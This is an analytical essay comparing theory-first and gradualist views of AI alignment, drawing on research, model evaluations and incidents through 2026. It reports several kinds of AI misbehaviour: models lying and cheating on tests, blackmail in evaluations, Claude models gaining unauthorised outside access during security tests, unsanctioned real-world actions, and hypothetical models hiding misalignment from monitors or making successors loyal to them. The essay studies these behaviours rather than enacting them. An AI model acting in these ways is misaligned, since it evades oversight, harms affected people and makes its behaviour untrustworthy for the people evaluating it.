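The alignment researcher Rohin Shah did not think an AI would need a formal theory to improve itself safely. It could copy itself, change the copy, test it on a range of problems and adopt the change only if the results were good. Shah thought he could, with high confidence, make a better human if he had a tool he understood reasonably well and could try things out before committing.

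Shah also expected most bugs to make an AI less competent without changing its goals. OpenAI's bots for the video game *Dota 2* had a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25, but they still learned to play well. If a change merely makes an AI worse at its job, the AI or its developers can notice and undo it. He thought small changes would be catastrophic mainly in an AI that explicitly maximises a utility function, and did not expect powerful AIs to work that way.

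Another reader said that tests on copies could miss a change to the way an AI judges changes, because the new version may approve of a result that the old one would have rejected. Eurisko, an early program that could modify itself, sometimes damaged itself badly, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. An AI might also accept many changes that each look worthwhile but together are likely to be disastrous. If every change carries a one in a thousand chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes is about 37 percent.

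Shah answered that the risk per change need not stay so high, because an AI could spend some of its time working out how to reduce it and could keep correcting its course along the way. Zhu was much more pessimistic about whether the correcting mechanism itself would survive. Something similar went wrong with NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars, one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Irretrievability*. Engineers could fix the lander's mistakes by sending it new software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another fix.

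Shah also doubted that formal reasoning would prevent Zhu's main worry, "daemons", which are processes inside an AI that do useful work until they have enough influence to pursue their own ends. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction inside AIXI, has strong mathematical guarantees, yet Shah considered it the clearest case in which daemons would arise. Zhu replied that these daemons mostly come from embedded agency, which Solomonoff induction leaves out, but agreed that zero-shot reasoning alone would not be enough to stop them.

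*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) partly supports Shah's doubt. In its simplified models, an AI optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people value, and catastrophic outcomes remain possible even if researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. The paper does not estimate the probability of these outcomes, which would require assumptions about which imperfect goals an AI is likely to have. It suggests designs that do not maximise anything, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. Jessica Taylor developed that idea at MIRI, so agent theory may help more by suggesting safer designs than by certifying dangerous ones.

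Zhu and Shah turned out to be picturing different AIs. Zhu mainly meant an AI produced by an intelligence explosion, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking within hours. Shah put the chance of that happening with the first AGI at about zero. He expected people to reach such an AI only after many generations of weaker ones, which could help them make it safe. He also thought people should build AIs that keep learning from humans what to do, so that humans keep helping to correct them.

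### Must an AI's motives be exactly right?

Carlsmith wrote a detailed critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book shortly before joining Anthropic. On his reading, they argue that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. But he objects that the book mostly shows that good behaviour will generalise imperfectly, while a catastrophe requires AIs to seek power over humans in situations they actually meet.

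Carlsmith accepts that imperfect motives would be disastrous in an AI that pushed as hard as it could towards some long-term outcome, because the best possible world by slightly wrong standards might be worthless by human ones. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs can tolerate more error in their motives. An image classifier, for instance, may recognise cats in a somewhat inhuman way. It misclassifies specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but does well on ordinary new photographs. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few odd cases, and still be honest whenever it matters. He has seen arguments that human values are fragile, but none showing that an AI with slightly wrong reasons for accepting correction would probably go on to seize power.

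He also questions whether the step from Before to After has to be large. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at the new level before giving it more freedom. It would then face new options, but it would be no smarter than the AI they had tested.

The comparison with cat pictures leaves out the possibility that an AI is behaving well to mislead its testers, which no image classifier does. Carlsmith acknowledges this and is very worried about it. He also worries that an AI might find a way around any list of forbidden actions. He calls relying on superintelligences with strange motives "extremely scary", and hopes that people can use AIs of intermediate ability to find something better. His critique is a good reply to the claim that the first critical try will almost certainly fail, but it doesn't show that failure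 is unlikely.

If he is right, n is lower than Yudkowsky and Soares think, because training has to meet an easier standard. He also gives a reason to lower u, the chance that developers use a theory and it suffices. He suspects that research on corrigibility has focused too much on agents that maximise a consistent utility function. An AI that accepts correction may be more like a person who refuses to lie, even when one lie now would prevent five later. A theory of ideal maximisers would describe that AI badly, but theorists could instead study agents that follow rules of this kind.

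### How one-shot engineering succeeds

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both draw on engineering projects that had to work first time. Carlsmith thinks the moon landing succeeded because engineers could first work in less risky settings that were similar enough to learn from. Yudkowsky puts more weight on understanding. He says good engineers start with an idea that well-established science already implies should work, and turn down projects that lack one. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like.

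The moon landing needed both theory and rehearsal. For centuries, physicists had understood the laws that govern a spacecraft's path, and the crews of Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 had orbited the moon before Apollo 11 landed on it. Those rehearsals were informative because engineers knew the same physics would apply to the landing.

Even the combination can fail. The team behind NASA's Mars Observer knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes, but lost contact with the spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a 6-megaton blast and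 got 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

People can also have the right theory and not act on it. According to one reader of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the same conditions in which one later did. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on strict operating rules. But the control system did not display a figure that operators needed to follow those rules.

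These cases suggest that tests on weaker AIs are more useful to someone who understands which of those AIs' properties will persist in stronger ones. That understanding does not have to come from agent theory. The theories behind the moon landing described the actual rocket, its fuel and the space it flew through, so they resemble a science of neural networks more than a theory of every possible agent.

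## Why do gradualists rate theory lower?

Gradualists expect developers to meet most alignment problems first in AIs too weak to cause a catastrophe, and to fix them there. If they are right, methods other than agent theory are less likely to fail, so theory has less to add. Many gradualists also doubt that theorists can work out in advance which problems will matter.

### Slow takeoff and prosaic AGI

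Paul Christiano, who gave this view much of its early form, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That worse version would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would, so on this account no AI goes from harmless to all-powerful in one step.

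Christiano's slow takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year.

In 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that matches people without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that its probability was above 10 percent, but saw an advantage in working on it because researchers could start at once. They did not know the details of the future system, but he thought this hindered their work less than people assumed. If their best guess about the design has a one in four chance of being right, knowing the true design would make their work at most four times as efficient.

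Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had strong evidence for this, because showing that a problem is unsolvable means ruling out every possible solution. If it was infeasible, people needed to find out early, since they would then have to agree not to build such systems.

He took the risks of prosaic AGI seriously. He imagined AIs that run businesses for profit, outcompete human organisations, influence government policy and eventually become too powerful for their owners or the police to control. He knew of no alignment method that was ready to use, and thought researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. So he wanted researchers to do conceptual work in advance, but on a particular kind of system rather than on agents in general.

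### Learning from each model

The large AI companies now plan for roughly the case Christiano described. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They acknowledged that some alternatives could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but thought it unclear whether these would be ready in time. Because they found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, they preferred methods that developers can quickly add to existing training.

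The gradualists' plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods on each model, find out which assumptions were wrong, and prepare for the next few generations instead of for an AI of unlimited ability.

This assumption doesn't limit how fast AI can improve in calendar time. If AIs take over AI research, many small steps might happen in very little time, and Shah and colleagues would respond by giving AIs more of the safety work too. They also accept that a single jump from chatbots to an AI that could replace all human economic activity would very likely bring a major problem they hadn't foreseen. So they agree with Soares that a sudden jump would be dangerous, but they don't expect one. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead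 author, had earlier called slow takeoff a major crux and guessed that a fast takeoff would carry roughly an 80 percent chance of doom.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment, which is why it initially held back its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It does not assume it can predict every alignment problem "solely from theoretical principles", but it also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

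OpenAI concludes that releasing models helps safety. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the post biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection does not undermine gradualism itself, since developers can learn a good deal from a model before releasing it. But a company can easily use "we learn from our mistakes" to justify taking more risks.

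### How feedback lowers the value of theory

If developers can keep fixing problems as they appear, they may never need a theory of agents. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, the models that companies had trained most heavily by reinforcement learning lied and cheated on tests often enough that Leike wrote a worried internal memo. Anthropic's models then improved on its best overall measure of alignment, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still by November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions are very effective.

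In one of Leike's examples, some extra training data and prompts cut blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero in tests, starting with Sonnet 4.5. This is less reassuring than it looks, because Kutasov and colleagues later found the same model misbehaving in situations far from its training. A gradualist can fairly reply that this is how iteration should work, since further testing exposed the weakness and researchers then found better methods. But iteration worked here only because the model misbehaved where researchers could see it.

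Feedback also shows which feared problems are real. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes a 2019 debate among leading AI researchers about whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. At the time, prominent systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models instead start with pre-training, where they learn to predict human writing and pick up a good deal about human values. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pre-training alone at 5 to 10 percent. By late 2025, after seeing much larger models, Hubinger had lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent.

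The same experience provided little evidence about Hubinger's greatest worry, training on long real-world tasks, because developers had done little of it. Feedback can rule out a danger only after someone has built the kind of system in which that danger would appear.

Theorists who work without feedback may also spend years on the wrong problem. In a December 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave an example of how quickly expert opinion can change. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. By the time of the interview, researchers preferred to leave that research out of the training data, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or tell it how to get around its safeguards. Theorists planning for AIs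 many generations away have good reason to be cautious if practitioners can reverse themselves on such a concrete question.

Defenders of agent theory say they study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics of realistic ones does not exist yet. They also hope to describe things that are only partly agents, such as markets, large organisations and language models. Starting with a tractable case is normal in science, but physicists who do this can usually check their results against experiments.

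Doubt about whether theorists are solving the right problem can widen the disagreement considerably. In the invented example with three worlds, the theory-first researcher valued theory about three times as highly as the gradualist. Suppose this doubt makes the gradualist think a finished theory is only a fifth as likely to be used and to suffice. The gradualist's total then falls from 0.022 to about 0.004, and the theory-first researcher values theory about fifteen times as highly.

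### How sure are they?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, holds one of the most confident versions of this view. Transformer reports that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he says he is fairly but not fully convinced, and expects existing tools "will probably suffice".

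He considers the sharp left turn the biggest objection to his view, since models may behave well only because they are still too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot from someone reading their written reasoning, and nobody has seen them plotting a takeover there. He sees no reason why they would suddenly start. This argument is weaker now than when he made it, because Lindsey has since reported that newer models can solve much more without writing out their reasoning.

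Garriga-Alonso also thinks an aligned model can help people supervise the next one, which will be only slightly smarter, and so on. He thinks the current level of effort on alignment is enough, which is a claim about the value of one more researcher. If everyone stopped at once, he wrote, the world would be "in terrible shape".

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, he found current models better aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using weaker but trustworthy AIs to monitor stronger ones.

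Others are less sure. Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it, but that he has seen no argument that shows we should expect it. He noted that developers were then training models by reinforcement learning on tasks lasting at most a week, which he thought would teach them to seek quick rewards rather than pursue ambitious long-term goals. Anthropic based major parts of its 2025 safety research on the hypothesis that a model is very likely to be aligned if developers keep catching and correcting signs of misalignment until no more appear, though it said it was not certain that this was true.

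Leike was more optimistic in 2026 than ever, but still called the problem unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Several of these people work for the companies whose models they are judging, though they also had more access to the models than outsiders did.

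### Olah's scale of difficulty

Christopher Olah compared how hard alignment might be with how hard other achievements are. It might be trivial, or about as hard as developing the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. People can then say how likely they think each level of difficulty is.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses the scale to argue that success with current models is weak evidence about the harder levels. If developers only have to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine. In that case, they need good tests and ways to train the faults away, and Hubinger expects them to succeed.

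At the Apollo level, developers have to align systems whose work they cannot fully check. A person who reads a model's output and sees a mistake can correct it, but nobody can reliably do this when the output is too complicated to understand. Developers also need to know that a model behaves well for the right reasons, since otherwise it may act differently where nobody can check. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be this hard, and recommends a large experimental programme:

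- interpretability, because a more capable model may become better at acting aligned without becoming better at hiding its thoughts;
- experiments on deliberately misaligned models, where researchers already know what is wrong and can see whether a remedy works;
- ways for AIs to help people oversee smarter AIs without anyone supplying the right answers;
- a science of generalisation that predicts, before training starts, how a model will turn out.

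Hubinger also wants developers to learn how to "one-shot" alignment, which means designing a training process that they trust to produce an aligned model even though they could not check the result. This is close to Yudkowsky's first critical try, but Hubinger would build that trust by testing the process on deliberately misaligned models, and Yudkowsky doubts that such tests can substitute for the critical try itself.

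Hubinger doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close. He gives no separate research programme for that level of difficulty, where a theory-first researcher might say that basic theory becomes essential. Someone can therefore raise their estimate of alignment's difficulty a long way, from the steam engine to Apollo, and still prefer experiments.

Difficulty also has to be weighed against the time available. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay that measures difficulty in person-years, judges alignment harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo program. It guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and doubts that people will finish it before superintelligence arrives.

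### "Easy mode"

In 2026, people could still read and understand what models produced, which Leike called doing alignment "on easy mode". Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, improving them will be like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 training AI for hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic ways of using AI to oversee AI had worked better than he expected, but that he expects "lots of stuff" to start breaking down once models are far beyond human level.

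Hubinger gives a reason misalignment might become harder to see as models get stronger. A language model can play many characters, and training favours those that do well at the task. A weak model does best by playing a weak AI, and if that AI is a bad one, its behaviour is drawn from fiction and is as blatant as blackmail. A stronger model might do better by imitating its prediction of a real superintelligence. If that character is misaligned, it may be much better at hiding its misalignment.

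Feedback can even make hidden problems more likely to survive. Companies fix the faults customers notice, so the ones that remain are those nobody sees. One critic compares this to a social network that changes its news feed whenever users complain, but never hears about harm that users don't trace to the feed. An optimist replied that so many people use AI systems that they will notice even slight misalignment. That seems right for everyday faults, but it is less convincing for an AI that deliberately behaves well whenever it might be caught.

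In an exchange with Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger also argued that a misaligned model could be disastrous long before it could take over. If people use the model to design its successor, it might make the successor loyal to it and leave the takeover to a later model. Hubinger also did not accept that each model would be only slightly smarter than the one helping to supervise it, arguing that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps growing. Hubinger gives none of these scenarios more than a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

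Leike hopes that people can leave the task of aligning a superintelligence to another AI. That AI would only need to be as good as they are at alignment research, and they would need to trust it more than themselves to do it well. Its abilities would be roughly human, so they could follow its work. Leike expects it to emerge from a series of small improvements to existing models, so developers could improve their safeguards along the way. If humans could ever solve alignment, so could this AI. Early work on agent theory would then be less valuable, even if the theory turns out to be necessary, because the AI could produce it later.

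Hubinger supports the plan but doesn't think it excuses people from working on the hard parts now. Aligning an AI to do the research might require solving some of them, and people who have never worked on them will struggle to judge its results. A race between companies might also leave too little time at the end. The UK AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that research done by AIs is likely to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so having them check each other's work helps less than having several people check each other's.

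Agent theory would be awkward to hand over in this way. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes real AIs, and Leike reports little progress on that kind of question.

### When a gradualist should still want theory

Gradual progress can still produce new kinds of problems. One mathematician who works on AI safety compares alignment to a series of waves, in which people who survive one wave must then face the next. Experience with chatbots may help with the next wave or two. After that, intuition may fail, as it did for physicists when they began to study very small things and had to rely on abstract mathematics. Agent theory could be one of the few guides to these later problems, especially if AIs become more like ideal agents as they improve.

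A gradualist can reply that researchers will be able to study the fourth wave once they reach the third, but that works only if the waves come slowly enough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Greenblatt argued that once AI can do AI research, one year could plausibly bring as much progress as the six years between GPT-3 and Claude Mythos. His median date for automating that research is 2031. If a theory takes ten years to develop and researchers have only one year's warning of the problem it addresses, they have to start before the problem appears.

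Agent theory might also be useful in a slow takeoff by reducing the "alignment tax", the extra expense of making an AI safe. Many companies may be building powerful AI at once, and they will all have to bear this expense. They might accept 1 percent more training time, but they are much less likely to accept a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. If trial and error produces methods that are safe but very expensive, a better understanding of agents might show developers which precautions they can drop.

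Some gradualists fear the reverse, that agent theory would at best lead to an elegant new design that is safe but too expensive to compete. It would then be nearly useless in a slow takeoff. This is a good reason to prefer theory that developers can apply to the systems they already build. When Wiblin asked Shah which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah gave an example of such theory, Redwood Research's work on AI control, which examines how well developers could contain a model that might be working against them. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but the work gave it a conceptual framework, including a distinction between models developers can trust and models they can't, and a way to measure how safe and how useful each set of precautions would be.

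## Has progress been smooth enough to learn from mistakes?

For gradualists to be right, capability has to grow without sudden jumps and slowly enough for people to respond, and people have to notice and correct their errors. Any of these conditions could fail while the others held. For example, growth could be smooth but too fast for developers, or slow while nobody notices the mistakes. The evidence so far that growth is smooth is fairly good, but there is less reason to be confident that people will have time to respond or will correct their errors.

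### Capability has grown in small steps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From March 2025 to March 2026, nine models in turn held the record score, which rose from 144.6 to 158.6. No model beat the previous record by more than 2.8 points. Scores have kept climbing since. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

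Gradualists assume that capability won't jump if inputs such as computing power grow gradually, so a chart of capability over time tests their assumption only indirectly. Ryan Greenblatt gives more direct evidence in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He observes that by August 2025, companies had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and that neither had produced any very large jumps in capability.

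However, the rate of progress has changed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's best scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line before and after its speed-up. Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI helping to build AI, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI also found no speed-up on one of its four measures of progress, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Even without a sudden jump in scores, a change in the rate of progress makes forecasts based on the old trend unreliable.

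### What a smooth loss curve can hide

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a more basic measure. It shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it to do anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

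In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-4's loss as about 0.91, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

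That is a small change in prediction for such a large change in ability. One reason is that loss is an average, so a rare skill hardly affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. The loss falls by

ln(90) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00045

OpenAI's loss fell by about that much every week from 2022 to early 2026, so nobody would notice the new skill on the chart.

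Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 500 steps that must all go right, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish it less than 1 percent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 percent right will finish it 61 percent of the time. This looks like a jump to someone who tracks only finished tasks, but tracking the error rate per step can make it predictable.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this effect in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points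 a year as newer models came out, about half as fast as the best such models were improving overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

Theory-first researchers have a fair point that developers preparing for the next model need to know what it will be able to do, and can infer from a smooth loss curve only that it will be better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

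### The pace leaves less and less time

Progress can be both smooth and fast if each model differs only a little from the last but new models arrive quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures pace by the length of tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on each task and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and progress on some capabilities was still exponential. In a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles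 every 210 days and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months.

Even specialists have misjudged this pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative by early March. The best model in January had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had one of about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks that long, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data were consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one, so a real jump could have gone unrecognised.

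Misbehaviour makes the measurements less reliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) stated the wider problem in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

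The acceleration is most striking in pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take more than three years at the old pace and under six months at the new one.

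That extrapolation is unreliable because the new line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of accumulated improvements arrived together when it fixed the problem. If so, the rate should drop once the backlog is gone. But a backlog is also one way steady research can produce a sudden gain, which is part of what gradualists hope won't happen.

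Progress looks slower on work that is hard to check. In METR's update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gave lengths 33 times those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those observed inside Google.

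These results suggest that developers have more time than the headline trend implies, but they are less reassuring about alignment. If AI improves fastest at work a computer can check, it will produce more capable systems before it produces the judgement needed to tell whether they are safe.

### Developers find errors, sometimes late

Mistakes from 2026 show that correction works but can be slow. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch, and in August staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, while assembling transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent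 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another problem. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of a security test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. It published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's assessment followed about eleven weeks later, on 23 October.

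These delays matter more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by more than half in eleven weeks. In the seven months that the January incident went unnoticed, they would more than triple. Developers would then be applying a lesson from one model to models that work alone on far longer tasks. At the historical rate, time horizons would only double in those seven months.

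METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are outside evidence on whether such a company would catch something worse. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic's next report covered the models it had in July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published that judgement in November, nearly four months later.

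In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

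Outside review also has limits. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

### Two readings of the same record

A gradualist can point out that all of these errors came from models too weak to cause a catastrophe. People found the errors, published them and changed their procedures, and an outside organisation publicly criticised the company's reasoning. Models that plotted competently would not blunder visibly in a transcript. On this view, METR can reasonably rely on limited capability, because the plan has always been to make mistakes while the models are still weak.

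A theory-first researcher can reply that limited capability is the one protection certain to disappear. If most of today's safety comes from it, a capability jump would suddenly remove that safety. We also know only about errors that left traces somebody recognised. Having Claude review Claude's transcripts is a good way to find careless behaviour, but it is less reliable at catching a model that is hiding something, especially if the reviewer shares that model's faults.

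I think the gradualist reading is right about the past year, but that year doesn't settle the theory-first objection. Gradualists need safeguards that can keep models safe by the time limited capability no longer does, and METR's reviews do not yet show that safeguards can do this.

### Can anyone test Soares's view?

In 2022, Soares asked whether he himself would keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence came in that it was easy. He replied that he was saying in advance what he would not count as such evidence, such as good answers to moral questions, so that nobody could later accuse him of making excuses. He wrote that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this does not make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He expected AIs to do better on various measures of alignment before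 a sharp left turn and thought this would create a false sense of security.

His list of what might persuade him is harder to use. It includes a technical understanding of intelligence, but he thinks work on that is going too slowly. He expected to recognise the relevant capability thresholds only when he saw them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to help. He also thought that most of the evidence people would get in advance was already available, so those who were still sceptical would probably remain so until it was too late.

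His view is still falsifiable, but this makes ordinary good news weak evidence against it. Suppose well-behaved models are 90 percent likely at this stage if gradualists are right and 80 percent likely if Soares is. Seeing them multiplies the odds that the gradualists are right by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which moves someone from 50 percent confidence in gradualism to 53 percent. In the invented example with three worlds, the same evidence lowers the value that the theory-first researcher places on theory by about 1 percent. An observation nine times as likely in the gradual world as in the sharp ones would lower that value by more than a third, from 0.064 to 0.040.

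Gradualists have a similar problem, because each year of smooth progress fits both their view and the view that the jump has not come yet. They too should say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### Observations that could separate the views

Neither side has committed itself to the predictions below, but they follow fairly directly from what each believes.

| Test | Gradualists should expect | Soares should expect |
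| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training a model, forecast which abilities it will have | Most forecasts hold, and misses are small | An important ability arrives far ahead of the forecast |
| Plant hidden misbehaviour in models and time its discovery | Discovery keeps up as models improve | Discovery slows or fails as models improve |
| Ask outside reviewers why they judge the risk low | Safeguards and alignment replace limited capability as the main reason | Limited capability remains the main reason until it no longer applies |
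| Let models do original research in fields far from their training | Behaviour stays good, or worsens slowly enough to correct | Behaviour holds at first, then changes abruptly |

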